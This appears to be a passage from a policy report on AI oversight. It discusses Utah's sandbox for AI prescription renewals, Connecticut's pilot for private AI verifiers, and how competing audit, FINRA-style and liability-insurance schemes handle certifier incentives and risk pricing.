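On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office that it had learned of the agreement only after it was signed. The board consists largely of physicians and advises the division that signed the agreement. It demanded an immediate shutdown and warned that automated renewals bypass important clinical safeguards, according to Medical Economics (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the board's call for a suspension.

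The office refused. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it found that the service was "operating safely at the standard of care" and pointed out that licensed physicians still oversaw the current phase. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the state thoroughly vets every company's safety plan and that each pilot runs for a limited period under strict monitoring.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also considered whether Doctronic should have to consult a patient's existing health record before renewing a prescription. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) sets out the advantages of access to the record and compares them with the information that American clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription. Ordinary practice is the right comparison, since many doctors renew prescriptions without seeing the patient. But the office wrote the memo in May, four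 months after the pilot launched. If it had consulted the board in the autumn, it could have considered medical questions like this one before the first patient took part.

The dispute shows that a sandbox can meet the law's requirement for a second agency's consent and still leave out the people who know most about the risk. The board could object to the pilot but not stop it. Patients and doctors can at least learn of the disagreement, because Utah published the agreement, the board's letter and the state's reply online. The White House has not been as open about its framework for reviewing frontier models.

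The office has to protect the public, but it also has to foster innovation, and it chose the company whose safety it now judges. If it ends a pilot early, its officials may look as if they chose badly. An independent review by people who had no part in choosing the company would therefore be worth more than another monthly report.

### Whether sandboxes protect anyone but firms

Evidence that sandboxes help companies is stronger than evidence that they protect the public. Britain's financial regulator opened an influential sandbox in 2016. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) found that firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering it. Investors apparently valued the regulator's attention. But the study measured funding, so it does not show whether those firms' customers lost less money or received better service than they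 would have otherwise.

Utah's pilot comes closer to measuring protection because Doctronic has to report adverse outcomes, but only those it becomes aware of. A patient who has a bad reaction may go to an emergency room whose staff have never heard of Doctronic. To count those cases, the state would have to match the list of renewals with hospital or insurance records. A public agency could arrange this more easily than a startup.

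The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* reports that Texas and Delaware have also adopted frameworks for AI sandboxes. Connecticut has only ordered a plan for one. Officials there must recommend any necessary legislation by January 1, 2028, and consider a program that several states could share, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026).

### Connecticut's pilot for private verifiers

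On May 27, 2026, Connecticut enacted SB 5, a broad AI law that included a pilot program for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to check AI developers or products. On June 2, the governor signed a second act that replaced the section on IVOs with a similar one.

The Connecticut General Assembly's original law, *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), scheduled the pilot for July 2027 to June 2030. Its replacement, *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), schedules it for October 1, 2027, to March 31, 2031.

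Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent verification organizations to check whether AI models meet standards that reflect best practices for preventing personal injury, property damage, privacy violations and other harms. Each applicant must name the harms it wants to prevent. For each risk, it must propose an acceptable level, a way to measure the risk and a target. It must also describe its methods, its staff's qualifications and its policies against conflicts of interest.

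An applicant might propose that a companionship app be allowed to fail to refer a suicidal user to a crisis service in at most 1 percent of test conversations. The department could approve or reject the application, but the private applicant would have decided what to measure and suggested how many failures to tolerate. How much risk to accept is a political question as well as a technical one, and the law does not require the department to consult the public about it.

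The replacement act also weakened the state's role in setting audit standards. SB 5 would have required the department to sign a memorandum of understanding with each IVO that defined the IVO's scope and set minimum standards for its audits. The new version drops the memorandum and has each IVO set the minimum standards itself. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) calls the two versions "substantially similar," but the department would have more influence negotiating the standards than reading them in an IVO's application.

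The state keeps other controls. IVOs must share data with the department and report to it every year. When a developer makes a material change to a verified model, the IVO must reassess it and, if necessary, suspend the verification. The commissioner can remove an IVO if its process is ineffective or misleading, or if it is not truly independent. The commissioner can also remove an IVO if a model it verified causes the harm that verification was supposed to prevent and the failure reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. The department has to do this work "within available appropriations," so the act guarantees it no extra money.

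### What a certificate is worth in court

Participation is voluntary, so the pilot depends on what developers gain from it. If someone sues over an injury or property damage caused by an AI model, the developer may show the court that an IVO had verified the model. The evidence must concern a specific harm or risk within the scope the state approved, so a privacy certificate would not help a company whose chatbot gave dangerous medical advice.

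The certificate does not block the lawsuit, and a jury may still decide that the developer was careless. The developer cannot use the certificate against the attorney general or a state agency, and it loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO required.

These limits protect victims but give developers less reason to join. Suppose a company has a one-in-ten chance each year of facing a $20 million lawsuit in Connecticut and would lose half of such cases. Its expected cost is $1 million a year. A certificate that lowered its chance of losing from 50 to 40 percent would save it $200,000 a year. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even a limited audit of a frontier developer costs $300,000 to $600,000, so this company would do better without a certificate. A complete shield would save it $1 million and make joining clearly worthwhile, but the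 injured person would recover nothing.

The department must evaluate the pilot with a policy institute at the University of Connecticut by December 31, 2028, and the institute then reports to the legislature by January 31, 2029. The evaluation must assess the pilot's performance, compare similar efforts in other states and recommend legislation. The institute chooses the criteria, which may include how many companies took part, whether the IVOs met their targets and how the pilot affected innovation.

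The second act delayed the start of the pilot by three months but didn't change the evaluation date, so evaluators will have only fifteen months of the pilot to study. In that time the department has to approve IVOs, and the IVOs have to check models. Someone would then have to be injured, sue and reach trial before anyone learned how juries treat a certificate. Evaluators will know how many companies joined, but probably not whether verified models do less harm. Companies that volunteer may have been safer to begin with, and the act doesn't require a comparison with similar models that no IVO has checked.

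### From regulatory markets to the FRONTIER Act

The idea is older than the current bills. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) proposed that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, wrote the paper with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. For self-driving cars, a government might set a maximum accident rate. Every manufacturer would have to hire a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to find the cheapest and most effective way to stay below that rate. The government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw their licenses.

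Officials know too little about AI to write detailed rules, a problem that Clark and Hadfield wanted to solve and Ball later emphasized. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025) proposed making participation voluntary. A developer that met a private body's standards would be protected from tort liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, when customers misused its models. Replacing an obligation with a voluntary exchange makes the plan easier for companies to accept, but it leaves out any company that doesn't want to take part.

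Fathom, the nonprofit Ball had advised, turned the idea into model legislation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Fathom backed California's SB 813, which would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the attorney general. Leicht had this kind of bill in mind when he warned legislators against handing AI governance to others. SB 813 failed this session. Virginia has told a state commission to study IVOs.

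In July 2026, House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Supporters compare this with oversight in other industries. A 2026 commentary in Fortune, for example, points out that Boeing would not decide alone whether an aircraft with a structural problem was ready to fly.

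| Proposal | Must developers take part? | What they gain | Who supervises the private bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Hadfield's regulatory markets | Yes | They meet a legal duty | The government that licenses them |
| Ball's private governance | No | Protection from suits over customers' misuse | A government that authorizes them |
| California's SB 813 (failed) | No | A shield from tort liability | The attorney general |
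| Connecticut's pilot | No | Evidence they can use in some private lawsuits | The Department of Consumer Protection |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Yes, for the largest | They meet a legal duty | Federal overseers |

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford. Clark and Hadfield's plan depends on government specifying the result it wants. If Congress doesn't, someone else has to decide what counts as safe enough, no matter who carries out the audits.

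Fathom now proposes combining the two approaches. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be mandatory for catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, because the stakes are too high to leave it to choice. For ordinary injuries and property damage, it prefers a voluntary system that would attract companies through better sales, clearer legal risk and access to insurance. The mandatory part resembles the FRONTIER Act as introduced, and the voluntary part resembles Connecticut's pilot.

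### Google's proposal for a single body

In June 2026 Google proposed a single industry-funded body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects their firms and can fine them or bar them from the business. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

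If there were only one verification body, a developer could not look for a more lenient one. Engineers would have a single standard to follow, and a small developer would not have to guess which certificate its customers will trust. But nobody could compare the results of rival methods, and that comparison was the main attraction of regulatory markets. If the single body chose a bad test, the whole industry would use it.

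FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending any one of them. A body for frontier AI might have five or six important members. If five companies funded it equally, losing one would remove a fifth of its budget, so a threat to withdraw would be serious unless the law made payment compulsory. The members might also agree on rules that suit large companies better than newcomers.

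FINRA's powers are acceptable partly because a public agency supervises it. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could shut a company out of the market would probably need similar public supervision. Fathom leaves open whether there should be one IVO or several, though it thinks competition suits voluntary verification better than mandatory verification.

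### Who chooses and pays the certifier

The Institute for Law & AI objects to IVO proposals in general because developers would typically choose and pay the organizations that certify them. An IVO that fails a model may lose the developer's business to a less strict rival. Competition is meant to improve IVOs, but it can also make them more lenient because their customers are the developers rather than the people at risk.

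The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's regulator on 473 plants. Half kept the usual system. For the others, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Later it also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

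Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were higher. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited then cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report. Gujarat's regulator later made random assignment of auditors a general rule.

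The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Measuring smoke from a chimney twice is also easier than checking a judgement about whether a model might deceive its developer. But the experiment is strong evidence that payment arrangements affect what auditors report. It also had everything a policy experiment needs, and a state regulator helped run it, which counts against the view that only companies can test rules this well.

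Connecticut could borrow part of this design. The act requires IVOs to have conflict-of-interest policies, but it does not prevent a developer from choosing the IVO it prefers. Under a plan published by Tech Policy Press, a common fund managed by an independent nonprofit would select and pay the assessors. Companies would still bear much of the cost, but none could reward an assessor for a favorable report.

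Supporters of IVOs answer that licensing makes them different from a privately hired consultant. An IVO that certifies unsafe models can lose its license, and with it all its customers. In Connecticut, the commissioner can remove an IVO if keeping it would not be in the public interest. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, one supporter, a member of Fathom, argues that the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois still let developers grade their own work, whereas verification would resemble an independent crash test.

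This is a good answer if the regulator can tell a lenient IVO from a strict one. Connecticut's department will receive data and annual reports, but it has no guaranteed extra budget and may lack the staff to repeat a difficult test. It might not discover a lenient IVO until a verified model has hurt someone. Gujarat's regulator did better because it checked a sample of the auditors' measurements as they came in. That kind of supervision requires technical expertise in government, which private verification was supposed to make less necessary.

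### Insurance instead of certificates

The Institute for Law & AI would rather require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that calls a dangerous model safe has to pay when the model causes harm, while a certifier that makes the same mistake has already collected its fee.

Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected annual loss is $10 million, so an insurer would charge somewhat more than that. If a better safeguard halves the risk, the insurer can lower the premium by about $5 million, which gives the developer a reason to install it if it costs less than that. A careless developer would pay more or find no insurer, and if insurance were mandatory, a developer without it could not operate. Insurance would also answer Leicht's objection that developers see lawsuits as too distant to worry about, because the premium is due this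 year.

But nobody knows whether the risk is 1 percent. Car insurers can study millions of accidents, while frontier AI has a short history and changes constantly. Suppose five developers work for five years without a billion-dollar accident. By the rule of thumb used for Doctronic's renewals, 25 company-years without a loss are compatible with an annual risk as high as 3/25, or 12 percent. The expected annual loss could then be anywhere from almost nothing to $120 million per company, and an insurer could not determine from the data which premium to charge.

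Ball's argument from ignorance also applies to insurers of businesses that use AI. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers often can't see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for or whether its safeguards exist. They therefore can't tell whether the riskiest companies are the most eager to buy cover, or whether customers become careless once they have it. Cyber insurance took roughly twenty years to mature, and even then insurers learned to price risks without learning to verify customers' precautions.

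So far, many insurers are moving away from covering these risks. An organization that writes standard policy forms introduced new exclusions for AI in January 2026, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. But Google has arranged AI cover for its cloud customers with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re, and Doctronic says it has the first malpractice policy for an AI. A policy for routine prescription renewals is much easier to price than one for a frontier model, because the drugs are familiar and each mistake affects one patient.

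The worst AI accidents might also cost more than any insurer could cover. American nuclear power plants have to carry private insurance, but Congress has limited the industry's total liability since 1957 because insurers would not cover all potential losses. A similar limit for AI would keep insurance affordable, but it would also remove much of a developer's financial reason to prevent the largest disasters. Insurance would work best for smaller harms that happen often enough for insurers to estimate the risk.

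Insurance and verification could support each other. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and now runs a nonprofit that promotes audits, told Fortune (2026) that insurers, investors or large customers might push developers to hire independent auditors. An insurer that depends on an auditor's report would want a strict auditor, which would partly offset the auditor's incentive to please the developer. Brundage's nonprofit has an interest in this outcome, since its funders include both Fathom and a company that insures AI.

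Insurers would still need a record of losses, and governments can help build one. Utah's agreement already requires Doctronic to report complaints, injuries and lawsuits to the state. Connecticut's IVOs will have to share data with the department, though the act lets the commissioner decide the form. If he asked every IVO to count injuries the same way, including those caused by models that had passed, insurers could begin to learn which certificates predict fewer claims.
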